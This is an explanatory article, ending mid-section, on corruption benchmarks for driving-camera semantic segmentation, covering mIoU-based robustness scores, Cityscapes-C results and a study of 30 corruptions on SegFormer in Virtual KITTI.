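# Image corruptions as a stress test for driving perception: which ones matter and which do not

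## What does a corruption test of a driving camera system measure?

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Driver assistance systems and automated vehicles use it to find the drivable surface in camera images and distinguish the objects on it. Most training and test images show clear daytime scenes. Cameras in service also produce grainy images in low light and blurred ones when the car moves fast, and developers want to know how this affects the labels.

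The cheapest way to test how a driving model handles degraded images is to distort existing labeled images with a program, run the model on the distorted copies, and compare its score with its score on the originals, called clean images. Researchers call a fixed distortion like this a corruption, though many papers call it a perturbation.

A test on stored images is a component-level test because it scores only the model's labels. A system-level test has a driving system act on distorted images and scores its driving. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) reports both kinds of test, with a segmentation model on stored images and a lane-keeping model in two simulators.

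### Scoring a segmentation

The standard score is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, it divides the pixels that prediction and truth share by the pixels that either gives to the class:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, FP (false positives) is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN (false negatives) is the number of pixels in the class that it misses.

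Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, of which 100 show a pedestrian and 900 show road. A model labels 90 pixels as pedestrian, and 70 of those labels are correct. It has missed 30 pedestrian pixels and mislabelled 20 road pixels, so the pedestrian IoU is 70 / (70 + 20 + 30), or 58%. The road IoU is 880 / (880 + 30 + 20), or 95%. The mean over the two classes, mIoU, is 76%. The model labels 95% of all pixels correctly, even though it misses 30% of the pedestrian pixels. The mIoU is lower than this overall accuracy because it gives the small pedestrian class the same weight as the large road class.

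Later driving benchmarks took much of their scoring from *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016). Cityscapes has 5,000 finely labelled street images, mostly from German cities, split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, with 19 classes used for evaluation. The scoring adds up true positives, false positives and false negatives over the whole test set before dividing, so a single ruined image hardly changes the result. Pixels that the annotators marked as unclear are skipped. Cordts and colleagues warn that intersection over union (IoU) favours objects covering a large area. A model can miss most distant pedestrians and still have a respectable pedestrian IoU if it gets the near ones right. They deliberately recorded nothing in heavy rain or snow, so the "clean" images show only fair weather.

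### What counts as a corruption

A corruption is a function c that takes a clean image x and an intensity level s, usually from 1 to 5, and returns a distorted image c(x, s). The correct label map y does not change. The function does not depend on the model under test, so every model can be tested on the same distorted images.

The condition on the labels rules out many corruptions. Rotating or shifting an image moves the car to other pixels, so the old label map becomes wrong. For this reason, Lambertenghi and colleagues, who collected 38 types of perturbation from the literature, left all affine transformations (shifting, scaling, rotating, shearing and mirroring) out of their segmentation test. They kept elastic distortion, which moves each pixel by a random offset, so even a perfect model could disagree with the labels along object edges. The effect seems small, since average IoU fell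 only from 0.66 to 0.63.

The corruption types that meet the definition include global adjustments, which change the whole image by one rule (brightness, contrast, white balance, saturation), and overlays, which are artificial shapes drawn over part of the image, such as lines, splatter or a black rectangle. Overlays show a weakness in the definition. If a black rectangle hides a car, the correct label is still "car", and the model has to guess it from the surroundings. Heavy noise or dense artificial fog causes the same problem less visibly. A low score can therefore mean either that the model is fragile or that the image no longer contained the necessary information, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

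A corruption differs from an adversarial attack in who chooses the distortion and how. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the distinction in two formulas. For a model f, corruption robustness is an average over a set of corruptions:

average over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over every small change δ within some budget b:

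minimum over δ, with size of δ below b, of P( f(x + δ) = y )

A corruption test measures a model's average performance under image changes that are usually easy to see and are not tuned to the model. An attacker searches for the change that hurts one particular model most, and that change may be invisible to a person. A good average score on corruptions therefore doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst case.

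Hendrycks and Dietterich define the average with each corruption weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the real world. Their benchmark instead gives every corruption and level the same weight, so its average is useful for comparing models but does not predict accuracy on the road.

Real snow and rain change the scene as well as the image, because snow covers the kerb and rain makes the road reflective. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 4,006 real driving images in fog, rain and snow and at night, and labelled them with the Cityscapes classes. They also drove each route in clear weather and matched the frames by satellite position. The matched frames show the same place from roughly the same viewpoint but with different traffic, so each bad-weather image needed its own labels, which took 3.3 hours on average.

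ACDC's annotators worked on each bad-weather image in two passes. They first labelled only what they could recognise beyond doubt in the image itself, then used the clear-weather frame and the original video to fill in or correct the rest. A mask records the pixels whose label changed between the passes. It can be used to separate regions that a person could not make out from regions that only the model got wrong. The standard corruption benchmarks do not include this distinction.

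### From ImageNet-C to Cityscapes-C

The current form of the test comes from image classification, where a model gives one label to a whole picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) at five levels each, producing 75 distorted versions of every image. The rules of the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, discourage training on these corruptions, since the aim is to measure how a model handles distortions it has not seen before. They allow ordinary augmentation such as cropping and mirroring. It is less clear whether photometric augmentation (random changes to the brightness, contrast and colour of training images) is acceptable, because it shows the model something close to the brightness corruption.

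In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the method to driving images. They adapted the corruption functions to images of any size and used them on three datasets, including the Cityscapes validation set, whose corrupted version is called Cityscapes-C. They built it for object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, kept only 33% of its clean score on Cityscapes-C, compared with 60% on a corrupted set of simpler everyday photographs.

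*Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) was the first large study for segmentation, with almost 400,000 distorted images from three datasets. Kamann and Rother found the ImageNet-C functions somewhat unrealistic and added three of their own: noise that is stronger in dark pixels, lens blur that grows towards the edge of the image, and the barrel distortion of a real lens. For the barrel distortion, they warped the label map together with the image, which is the other way to keep the labels correct.

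The name Cityscapes-C now covers two lists of corruptions, so averages from one should not be compared with averages from the other. Michaelis and colleagues use 15 corruptions for the final test and reserve four more (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for development. Kamann and Rother's selection from ImageNet-C includes those four but omits zoom blur, elastic distortion and pixelation, for a total of 16. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) averages over 16 corruptions, while *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) uses the list of 15, and only at severity level 3.

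Two segmentation models, DeepLabv3+ and SegFormer, recur in these studies. *Encoder-Decoder with Atrous Separable Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepLabv3+, a convolutional network that gathers context at several scales and then refines the object boundaries. The part that extracts features from the image, called the backbone, is interchangeable and can be a small network such as MobileNet-V2 or a large one such as Xception-71. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced the second model in *SegFormer*. It is a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the image to one another, and comes in sizes from B0 to B5.

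Lambertenghi and colleagues tested SegFormer on Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-rendered copies of five real driving sequences. The renderings come in several kinds of weather. *Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) later updated them.

### The scores in use

Write M(c, s) for a model's mIoU under corruption c at level s, and M(clean) for its mIoU on clean images. The simplest score is the mean mIoU over levels:

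mean mIoU for c = [ M(c, 1) + … + M(c, 5) ] / 5

Averaging again over all corruptions gives one figure for the whole benchmark. Two corruptions can have the same average but affect scores differently across severity levels. In the SegFormer test by Lambertenghi and colleagues, a false-colour filter (which swaps, inverts or averages the colour channels) and phase scrambling (which garbles the image by altering its frequency components) both averaged 0.50, against 0.66 on clean images. The false-colour filter lowered the score at every level, to between 0.58 and 0.34. Phase scrambling had no effect on the score at its least harmful level but reduced it to 0.23 at its most harmful.

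This mean depends on which levels are included. Kamann and Rother average noise over only levels 1 to 3 because its effect is so strong, and Zhou and colleagues follow them.

Retained accuracy divides the corrupted score by the clean one:

retained accuracy = mean mIoU under corruption / M(clean)

Michaelis and colleagues call the same ratio relative performance under corruption, and Zhou and colleagues call it the retention rate. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone falls from 76.6 to 36.8, retaining 48%, while SegFormer-B5 falls from 82.4 to 65.8, retaining 80%. More recently, *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* (2024) uses the ratio to report its improvements to SegFormer on Cityscapes-C.

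Worst-case mIoU takes the lowest score over all corruptions at one level:

worst-case mIoU at level s = minimum over c of M(c, s)

Agnihotri and colleagues introduced this worst-case measure for segmentation under the name Generalization Ability Measure. It suits a safety argument better than a mean does, because good results on easy corruptions cannot make up for a collapse on a hard one. However, it covers only the corruptions tested, and the worst one can differ between models. In Kamann and Rother's results, averaged over severity levels, Xception-71 scores lowest on impulse noise (scattered bright or dark pixels), while ICNet, a fast lightweight model, scores lowest on snow.

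The last two scores compare a model with a fixed reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich had divided each classifier's error by the error of AlexNet, an early neural network, so that hard corruptions would not swamp easy ones in the average. Kamann and Rother adapted this to segmentation. They define the degradation D as 1 − mIoU, add it up over the levels, and divide. The result is the Corruption Degradation (CD):

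CD = sum over s of D(model) / sum over s of D(reference)

The relative Corruption Degradation (rCD) first subtracts each model's degradation on clean images, so that only the loss due to the corruption counts:

rCD = sum over s of [ D(model) − D(model, clean) ] / sum over s of [ D(reference) − D(reference, clean) ]

For both, a value below 100% means that the model did better than the reference.

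### One result, three impressions

In Kamann and Rother's Cityscapes results, for example, Xception-71 scores 78.6 on clean images and 14.9 under Gaussian noise, which adds a random value to every pixel. The reference model, MobileNet-V2, scores 72.0 and 6.4. Degradation under noise is 100 minus the score, or 85.1 for Xception-71 and 93.6 for MobileNet-V2, so CD is 85.1 / 93.6, or about 91%. Noise lowers the two models' scores by 63.7 and 65.6 points, so rCD is 63.7 / 65.6, or about 97%. Xception-71's retained accuracy is 14.9 / 78.6, or 19%.

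Judged by CD alone, Xception-71 seems somewhat more robust than the reference model. Judged by rCD alone, the two seem practically equal. Xception-71's retained accuracy of 19% shows a collapse, but it also makes the model look twice as robust as MobileNet-V2, which retains 9%.

The measures disagree because they use different quantities. CD divides two errors that are both close to the ceiling of 100 points, so their ratio is always near one. rCD divides two losses in accuracy, both large because each model lost most of the accuracy it had. Retained accuracy uses the small amounts that remain, where a gap of a few points makes a large ratio.

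Cordts and colleagues scored a constant guess that ignores the test image and gives each pixel position its most frequent label in the training images. It reached about 10% mIoU. Under noise, MobileNet-V2 scores below this guess and Xception-71 only a little above it, though the comparison is rough because the guess was scored on the test images and the noise results come from the validation images. Both models have failed for practical purposes, so the choice between 91%, 97% and "twice as robust" matters little.

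The results for other corruptions in the same study change how the scores can be interpreted. The table gives the published mIoU values and the ratios calculated from them.

| Corruption | mIoU, Xception-71 | mIoU, MobileNet-V2 | CD | rCD | Retained, Xception-71 | Retained, MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 78.6 | 72.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 14.9 | 6.4 | 91% | 97% | 19% | 9% |
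| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.7 | 66% | 52% | 87% | 72% |
| Realistic lens blur | 76.4 | 70.5 | 80% | 147% | 97% | 98% |

Xception-71 scores clearly better on every measure under the brightness change, where neither model is near the floor or the ceiling. Under lens blur, it is better by CD, because it still labels more pixels correctly, but much worse by rCD, because it lost 2.2 points and the reference lost 1.5. rCD turns that 0.7-point difference into a ratio of 147%. Kamann and Rother noticed this instability and left lens blur out of their averages.

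Both relative scores also favor models that have little accuracy to lose. The constant guess of Cordts and colleagues would retain 100% of its accuracy under any corruption and have an rCD of zero. The effect is milder in real models. Among the models outside the DeepLabv3+ family that Kamann and Rother tested, those with higher clean accuracy mostly had a lower CD, but their rCD stayed above 100%, so whether the more accurate models count as more robust depends on the score. Michaelis and colleagues rank models by the mean score under corruption and require every benchmark entry to report the clean score and the retained accuracy as well.

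## Which distortions lower segmentation accuracy most, and which least?

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran SegFormer on images distorted in 30 ways, about twice as many as in the standard lists of 15 or 16. Impulse noise, Gaussian noise and the blending of image regions lowered mIoU the most, from 0.66 to between 0.41 and 0.43 on average. Changes in white balance, brightness and contrast had almost no effect, as was the case for most of the shapes drawn over the image.

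### A catalogue of 38 corruptions

Lambertenghi and colleagues presented their study at a software-testing conference in April 2025. They wanted to know which distortions are best at exposing failures, so they first collected the ones that other researchers had used. They searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed articles, and the preprint server arXiv for abstracts with the keywords "DNN" (deep neural network), "image perturbation" and "ADAS" (advanced driver assistance systems). The search found 2,943 papers. They ranked these by citations and year, read from the top, followed up references, and stopped once ten studies in a row had added nothing new. This gave them 20 relevant sources and 38 types of corruption, which they sorted into eight families:

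- Noise: Gaussian noise adds a random value to every pixel, and Poisson noise does the same with values from a different distribution. Impulse noise scatters very bright or dark pixels over the image, speckle noise adds a granular texture, and JPEG artefacts imitate file compression.
- Blur and focus: Defocus blur imitates a lens that is out of focus, motion blur adds streaks, and zoom blur smears the image outwards from a central point. Gaussian blur smooths the image with bell-shaped weights, and a low-pass filter replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood.
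- Weather: Frosted glass imitates frost on the lens, snow adds flakes, and fog washes out contrast and colour. Changes of brightness and contrast also belong to this family.
- Distortion: Elastic distortion moves each pixel by a random offset, pixelation gives each block of pixels its average colour, sample pairing blends two regions of the image, and sharpening exaggerates edges.
- Affine transformations: These shear, scale, shift, rotate or mirror the image.
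- Graphic patterns (overlays): Splatter adds black patches, cutout adds black rectangles, and two others add dotted lines or black zigzags. The Canny edge overlay finds the outlines in an image and draws them on top of it.
- Colour and tone: False colour swaps, inverts or averages the colour channels, and phase scrambling garbles the image through its frequency components. Histogram equalisation spreads out the pixel intensities to raise contrast, white balance adjusts the colours so that white areas look white, and posterisation reduces the number of distinct colours. Greyscale and saturation changes complete the family.
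- Generative: One type uses a neural network to give the image the look of another domain, and the other applies an artistic style.

Most of the 20 sources deal with general image recognition rather than driving, so some entries in the catalogue look like nothing a car camera would record. The dotted lines, zigzags and edge overlays, for example, all come from MNIST-C, a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits.

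*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes the software behind the study and lists the same eight families. Its list is easier to use because some column headings in the 2025 overview table do not match their contents (fog, for instance, is under "focus").

Other studies group distortions differently. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, keeps the four groups of ImageNet-C and lists JPEG compression, contrast, elastic distortion and pixelation as "digital". The catalogue of 38 lists JPEG compression under noise and contrast under weather. Averages for "noise" or "weather" are therefore not comparable between studies that group distortions differently.

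### The filter for valid driving images

Lambertenghi and colleagues inspected each type of distortion by hand and kept those that preserve the scene's content and still produce a valid driving image. If a distortion hides the road or turns it upside down, a failure reveals little about the model, so they dropped rotation, shearing and mirroring. They also dropped both generative types, because the domain-changing networks work only on images similar to their training data and style transfer exaggerated textures and colours unrealistically.

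Scaling and shifting passed the filter, but only for the driving tests. The study left the whole affine family out of the segmentation tests on the grounds that transforming the label maps to match was infeasible. This seems too strict, since Kamann and Rother had already transformed label maps for barrel distortion, and shifting them by whole pixels is easier. As a result, the study has no segmentation scores for a camera that has slipped out of position, which is a more plausible fault than a zigzag line.

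The researchers excluded zoom blur because it took too long to compute. In the driving tests, the software distorts each frame while the simulator runs, and at 30 frames per second it has 33.3 milliseconds per frame. Most corruptions took less than 10 milliseconds, but zoom blur took 95.6. The researchers also left it out of the segmentation test, although speed hardly matters for stored images, so the results don't show how much it lowers segmentation accuracy.

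After these exclusions, 30 types remained for segmentation. Increased and decreased saturation have separate scores, so there are 31 results.

### SegFormer on an unseen highway

Lambertenghi and colleagues used SegFormer-B0, the smallest version of SegFormer, already trained on Cityscapes. They fine-tuned it on three Virtual KITTI scenes in normal weather, using 90% of the images for training and 10% for validation, and went through the training images ten times. They then tested it on a fourth scene, also in normal weather.

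The test scene, a highway, differs considerably from the training scenes. *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (Gaidon, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes the training scenes as a crowded urban area, an urban road leading to a busy intersection, and another busy intersection seen from a stationary camera. The change of setting therefore probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy even on clean images, where the mIoU is 0.66.

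The researchers applied each corruption to the test images at five intensity levels, the highest being the strongest at which they could still understand the scene. They calculated the mIoU at each level and reported the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of the five scores.

### The scores

The table gives the mean mIoU over the five levels, with the score at the most harmful level in brackets. Each family mean is the plain average of the means in its row. The clean score is 0.66 throughout.

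| Family | Family mean | Mean mIoU of each corruption (most harmful level) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.50 | Impulse 0.41 (0.21), Gaussian 0.43 (0.23), Poisson 0.50 (0.32), speckle 0.58 (0.41), JPEG 0.59 (0.56) |
| Distortion | 0.58 | Blending of regions 0.41 (0.20), pixelation 0.62 (0.53), elastic 0.63 (0.61), sharpening 0.66 (0.64) |
| Blur and focus | 0.60 | Defocus 0.57 (0.47), Gaussian blur 0.58 (0.46), motion 0.63 (0.58), low-pass filter 0.63 (0.62) |
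| Colour and tone | 0.61 | False colour 0.50 (0.34), phase scrambling 0.50 (0.23), less saturation 0.64 (0.60), more saturation 0.65 (0.64), histogram equalisation 0.65 (0.64), posterisation 0.65 (0.62), greyscale 0.66 (0.62), white balance 0.66 (0.66) |
| Weather | 0.63 | Fog 0.56 (0.29), frosted glass 0.62 (0.54), snow 0.64 (0.56), brightness 0.66 (0.65), contrast 0.66 (0.65) |
| Overlays | 0.65 | Canny edges 0.63 (0.63), cutout 0.64 (0.60), splatter 0.65 (0.64), dotted lines 0.66 (0.65), zigzags 0.66 (0.65) |

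Six of the 31 corruptions account for more than 60% of the accuracy lost across the whole table, and each has a mean of 0.50 or less. Another five (fog, speckle noise, JPEG artefacts, defocus blur and Gaussian blur) have means between 0.56 and 0.59, and the remaining 20 have means of 0.62 or above. Sixteen corruptions leave the model with at least 90% of its clean score even at their most harmful level.

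Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one distortion is worse than another. Fog, snow, sharpening and greyscale each score 0.67 at their least harmful level, which is above the clean score, but they are unlikely to improve segmentation. The published standard deviations measure how much the score varies between intensity levels, not between repeated experiments, so they can't be used to judge whether a small difference is due to chance. The results support ranking impulse noise as worse than defocus blur, but the difference between splatter and dotted lines is too small to rank them.

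The result for blended regions is harder to interpret than the one for impulse noise, although both have a mean of 0.41. The technique comes from *Data Augmentation by Pairing Samples for Images Classification* (2018), which proposed averaging two whole training images pixel by pixel as a training aid. This lowered the error of one image classifier from 33.5% to 29.0%. Lambertenghi and colleagues instead blend two regions of the same image, with varying strength. If a strong blend puts a patch of sky over the road, the image mostly shows sky at that spot, but the label map still has road. Predicting sky there lowers the model's score even though it matches what is visible.

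The researchers excluded affine transformations because of this same mismatch between image and labels. It is unclear how much of the fall to 0.20, the lowest score in the study, comes from the mismatch. Impulse noise doesn't move any objects, so the fall to 0.21 it causes is better evidence that the model is fragile.

### Differences within a family

The mean of 0.61 describes the colour and tone family poorly, because six of its eight results lie between 0.64 and 0.66 and the other two are at 0.50. The same is true of the distortion family's mean, with one corruption at 0.41 and three between 0.62 and 0.66.

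The clearest contrast is between false colour and white balance, which both change colour across the whole image and leave every object in place. White balance had no measurable effect, with an mIoU of 0.66 at all five levels, while false colour lowered the score at every level. Greyscale removes colour, yet its mean score equals the clean score, so SegFormer evidently loses much less accuracy when colours are missing than when they are wrong.

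How a researcher implements false colour probably matters too. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested image classifiers on a related distortion that replaced each colour with its opposite but kept every pixel's brightness the same. They counted it among the comparatively minor distortions. Swapping or inverting colour channels, as Lambertenghi and colleagues do, can also change brightness, as when inversion turns a bright sky dark.

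Phase scrambling is in the colour family mainly because it operates on the colour channels. Its effect is quite different. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). In the version that Geirhos and colleagues used, the amplitudes stay as they are and each phase φ receives a random shift:

φ_new = φ + ε, with ε drawn evenly from −w to +w

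The width w ranges from 0 to 180 degrees. The image keeps its overall mix of coarse and fine detail, but the waves no longer line up, so edges and shapes dissolve. This distortion is more like noise than a colour adjustment. If it were classed as noise, false colour would be the only colour change in the table with a large effect.

The weather family's mean of 0.63, on the other hand, is misleadingly high. It makes bad weather look almost harmless, but two of the family's five members only change brightness or contrast, which does not lower accuracy on average. Without them, the mean is 0.61. The family also has no artificial rain.

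The effects vary less within the noise and blur groups. Speckle noise and JPEG artefacts lower accuracy about a third as much as impulse noise. Defocus and Gaussian blur lower it roughly three times as much as motion blur and the low-pass filter. The low-pass filter's five scores all lie between 0.62 and 0.64, so part of the reason it does little harm even at the highest level may be that the chosen levels barely increase its strength.

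### What the average over levels hides

Fog and defocus blur look equally harmful by their means, 0.56 and 0.57. At the most harmful level, defocus blur still leaves an mIoU of 0.47, while fog leaves 0.29. The average of the other four fog levels follows from the published figures:

(5 × 0.56 − 0.29) / 4 = 0.63

The model lost little accuracy at most fog levels, but at the worst level tested it lost 56% of its clean score. A developer who looked only at the means would expect fog to lower the score by 15%.

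Speckle noise and JPEG artefacts also lower the score by almost the same amount on average. Speckle noise has no effect on the score at its mildest but reduces it to 0.41 at its most severe, while JPEG artefacts keep it between 0.56 and 0.62 at every severity. Which of the two is worse therefore depends on whether the camera will be exposed to mild or severe corruption.

Ranking the distortions by their most harmful level changes the order somewhat. Blending of regions, impulse noise, Gaussian noise and phase scrambling come first, with scores between 0.20 and 0.23. Fog is fifth, ahead of Poisson noise and false colour, although both have lower means. Overlays and most global adjustments stay at the bottom whichever score is used.

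### "All categories" or only some?

The study's results section reports little to no effect on segmentation from the low-pass filter, brightness, contrast and all the overlays. The discussion adds histogram equalisation and white balance to this list. Yet the abstract states that "all categories of image perturbations" expose robustness issues, and the introduction claims that all the perturbations expose failures in both the segmentation test and the driving tests. The boxed answer to the research question refers only to "most" perturbations.

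The abstract's claim is defensible if it refers to families and to both kinds of test together, because every family caused some failed drives in the simulators. For segmentation alone, it holds for five of the six families. It holds for the sixth, overlays, only if a fall in mIoU from 0.66 to 0.60 under the most harmful black rectangles counts as a robustness issue. The introduction's claim does not hold, because white balance left mIoU unchanged at every level, and the zigzag overlay caused no failed drives in either simulator and lowered mIoU by at most about 0.01.

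SegFormer-B0's mean score over all 31 results is 0.60, about 90% of its clean score, which makes the model look robust. Its mean over the five kinds of noise is 0.50. Adding more harmless corruptions to the list would raise the overall mean further without any change to the model, so the choice of corruptions matters to anyone who uses the study to build a test.

### Limits of the test

The results come from one small model and one highway drive. Consecutive frames look much alike, so they provide less evidence than the same number of images from different places.

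The drive is also computer-rendered. According to Cabon and colleagues, the original Virtual KITTI mostly used standard rendering methods and applied no post-processing. The clean images therefore probably lack the grain and lens blur of a real camera. Fine-tuning on them could make a model more sensitive to noise, though the earlier training on real Cityscapes photographs should work against this. The study tested neither possibility, but it cautions that a simulation cannot fully reproduce the hardware-specific noise and physical wear of real sensors.

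There is some evidence on how well the rendered scenes substitute for real ones, but only for tracking cars. Gaidon and colleagues found that trackers behaved similarly on the real videos and their rendered copies. But when Cabon and colleagues trained a car detector on the rendered copies and used it for tracking in real videos, it reached 61% accuracy, compared with 84% after training on the real versions. Improved rendering raised the 61% to 72%. Neither experiment shows whether corruptions affect segmentation equally in rendered and real images.

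The scores are also limited because they are averaged over classes. NAVER LABS Europe's *Virtual KITTI dataset* page lists 14 label categories, including road, car, truck, pole, traffic light and traffic sign, but no pedestrians or cyclists. The scores therefore don't measure how well the model detects the most vulnerable people on the road.

For the classes that do exist, a small change in the average can hide a large change in one of them. If all 14 count equally, a single class has to lose 0.42 of its IoU to lower the mean by 0.03:

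0.42 / 14 = 0.03

A corruption with an mIoU of 0.63 could therefore have lowered accuracy slightly for every class, or it could have caused the model to miss most traffic signs. The paper gives no scores by class, so "little to no effect" applies to the average and not necessarily to each kind of object.

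## Does the ranking hold for other models and datasets?

Results for other networks on Cityscapes-C support most of the Virtual KITTI ranking. Noise lowers accuracy a lot, and brightness changes lower it much less for most networks. The large exception is snow, which hardly affected SegFormer on Virtual KITTI but is among the most harmful corruptions on Cityscapes-C for both older networks and SegFormer.

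### Twelve older networks

Kamann and Rother tested twelve convolutional networks from before transformers became common in segmentation. Six were versions of DeepLabv3+ with different backbones, trained on clean images with random scaling as the only augmentation. The other six included PSPNet and GSCNN, the most accurate of the twelve on clean images.

The table lists all 19 corruptions, from most to least harmful for Xception-71, the strongest DeepLabv3+ backbone. The last column gives the scores that Xie and colleagues published for SegFormer-B5 two years later. Retained accuracy is in brackets. The averages for noise cover only levels 1 to 3, so noise at full strength does more harm than these averages show.

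| Corruption | Twelve older networks, lowest to highest mIoU | Xception-71 | SegFormer-B5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 65.9–80.9 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| Impulse noise | 2.6–17.3 | 10.8 (14%) | 63.4 (77%) |
| Gaussian noise | 5.5–17.0 | 14.9 (19%) | 57.8 (70%) |
| Snow | 6.3–19.3 | 18.8 (24%) | 40.7 (49%) |
| Shot (Poisson) noise | 6.6–21.6 | 19.4 (25%) | 52.3 (63%) |
| Frost | 11.0–32.6 | 20.2 (26%) | 49.9 (61%) |
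| JPEG compression | 12.0–40.2 | 40.2 (51%) | 58.8 (71%) |
| Speckle noise | 16.6–43.7 | 41.2 (52%) | 72.8 (88%) |
| Saturation | 27.5–70.7 | 47.1 (60%) | 80.1 (97%) |
| Noise strongest in dark pixels | 18.8–50.2 | 50.2 (64%) | – |
| Spatter | 30.5–50.7 | 50.4 (64%) | 68.4 (83%) |
| Frosted glass | 32.5–52.8 | 52.0 (66%) | 64.1 (78%) |
| Contrast | 32.6–61.9 | 58.7 (75%) | 77.7 (94%) |
| Gaussian blur | 34.1–60.4 | 60.4 (77%) | 69.8 (85%) |
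| Defocus blur | 31.1–60.9 | 60.9 (77%) | 68.6 (83%) |
| Fog | 27.3–67.9 | 64.1 (82%) | 78.5 (95%) |
| Motion blur | 42.7–64.1 | 64.1 (82%) | 69.1 (84%) |
| Brightness | 41.0–75.9 | 68.0 (87%) | 81.0 (98%) |
| Barrel distortion | 35.7–73.0 | 71.0 (90%) | – |
| Realistic lens blur | 61.1–80.3 | 76.4 (97%) | – |

The same few corruptions are the most harmful across the twelve older networks. Snow is the worst for five of them, impulse noise for four and Gaussian noise for three. No network scores above 20 under any of these three, and frost is nearly as harmful.

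The rest of the ranking varies more between networks. PSPNet retains 39% of its accuracy when saturation changes, while GSCNN retains 87%. GSCNN also has the highest scores under brightness, contrast, fog and frost, but the lowest under Gaussian noise, impulse noise and JPEG compression. A developer who tested it only with colour and lighting changes would have concluded that it was the most robust network of its time.

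Under barrel distortion, all six DeepLabv3+ versions retain between 90% and 94%, while all six other networks retain between 53% and 57%. This clear gap suggests a cause that all the DeepLabv3+ versions share. Their multi-scale module is probably not the cause, since Xception-71 still retained 94% without it. A difference in training or evaluation seems possible, but the study's results don't establish this.

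Results differ even between types of noise. Xception-71 kept 64% of its accuracy under Kamann and Rother's more realistic noise, which is strongest in dark pixels, but only 19% under Gaussian noise. The two types may not be equally strong at the same level, so this doesn't prove that realistic noise is less harmful.

### SegFormer on the same corruptions

SegFormer-B5 scores higher than all twelve older networks under every shared corruption. Xie and colleagues report a gain of up to 588% for Gaussian noise, but that figure compares SegFormer with ICNet, which scored 8.4. The gain over Xception-41, the best of the older networks under Gaussian noise, is 240%.

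The order of the corruptions changes less than the scores do. The rank correlation between Xception-71 and SegFormer-B5 is about 0.75 over the 16 shared corruptions, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression harm both models, and brightness harms them least.

Saturation's rank changes the most. It is fairly harmful for most of the older networks, which retain between 39% and 66%, but SegFormer-B5 retains 97%. SETR, an earlier transformer that Xie and colleagues also tested, retains 95%. GSCNN, a convolutional network, retains 87%, so the transformer design may not be the whole explanation. Training could also matter. Xie and colleagues list only resizing, flipping and cropping as augmentations, but their training code may have included colour changes that the paper doesn't mention.

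The SegFormer scores for impulse noise and shot noise were probably swapped. *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* reports scores of 55.2 for impulse noise and 65.4 for shot noise in a new test of SegFormer-B5. The 2021 scores were 63.4 and 52.3, almost the reverse. For the other 14 corruptions, the two tests differ by at most 2.4 points. If Xie and colleagues swapped the two scores, SegFormer-B5 retains 63% under impulse noise rather than 77%, and impulse noise is worse than Gaussian noise, as it is for Xception-71 and in the Virtual KITTI study.

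### Why snow is harmful on Cityscapes-C and harmless on Virtual KITTI

Snow harms SegFormer-B5 more than any other corruption on Cityscapes-C, and the model retains 49% under it. In the Virtual KITTI study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, SegFormer-B0 retained 97% under snow. B0 is smaller and generally weaker, so one would expect it to retain less than B5.

The new SegFormer test also covers B0, so we can compare the same architecture at the same size on both datasets. The table gives its retained accuracy for the 13 corruptions whose names match. Frost is missing because Lambertenghi and colleagues tested frosted glass instead.

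| Corruption | SegFormer-B0, Cityscapes-C | SegFormer-B0, Virtual KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 29% | 97% |
| Gaussian noise | 33% | 65% |
| Impulse noise | 35% | 62% |
| JPEG compression | 50% | 89% |
| Frosted glass | 67% | 94% |
| Speckle noise | 67% | 88% |
| Defocus blur | 77% | 86% |
| Gaussian blur | 78% | 88% |
| Motion blur | 78% | 95% |
| Fog | 86% | 85% |
| Contrast | 87% | 100% |
| Saturation | 94% | 97–98% |
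| Brightness | 96% | 100% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.53. Without snow, it rises to about 0.72, close to the agreement between Xception-71 and SegFormer-B5.

The architecture and size are the same, so they cannot have caused the reversal. The training differs because Lambertenghi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rendered scenes, but those scenes showed normal weather and no snow.

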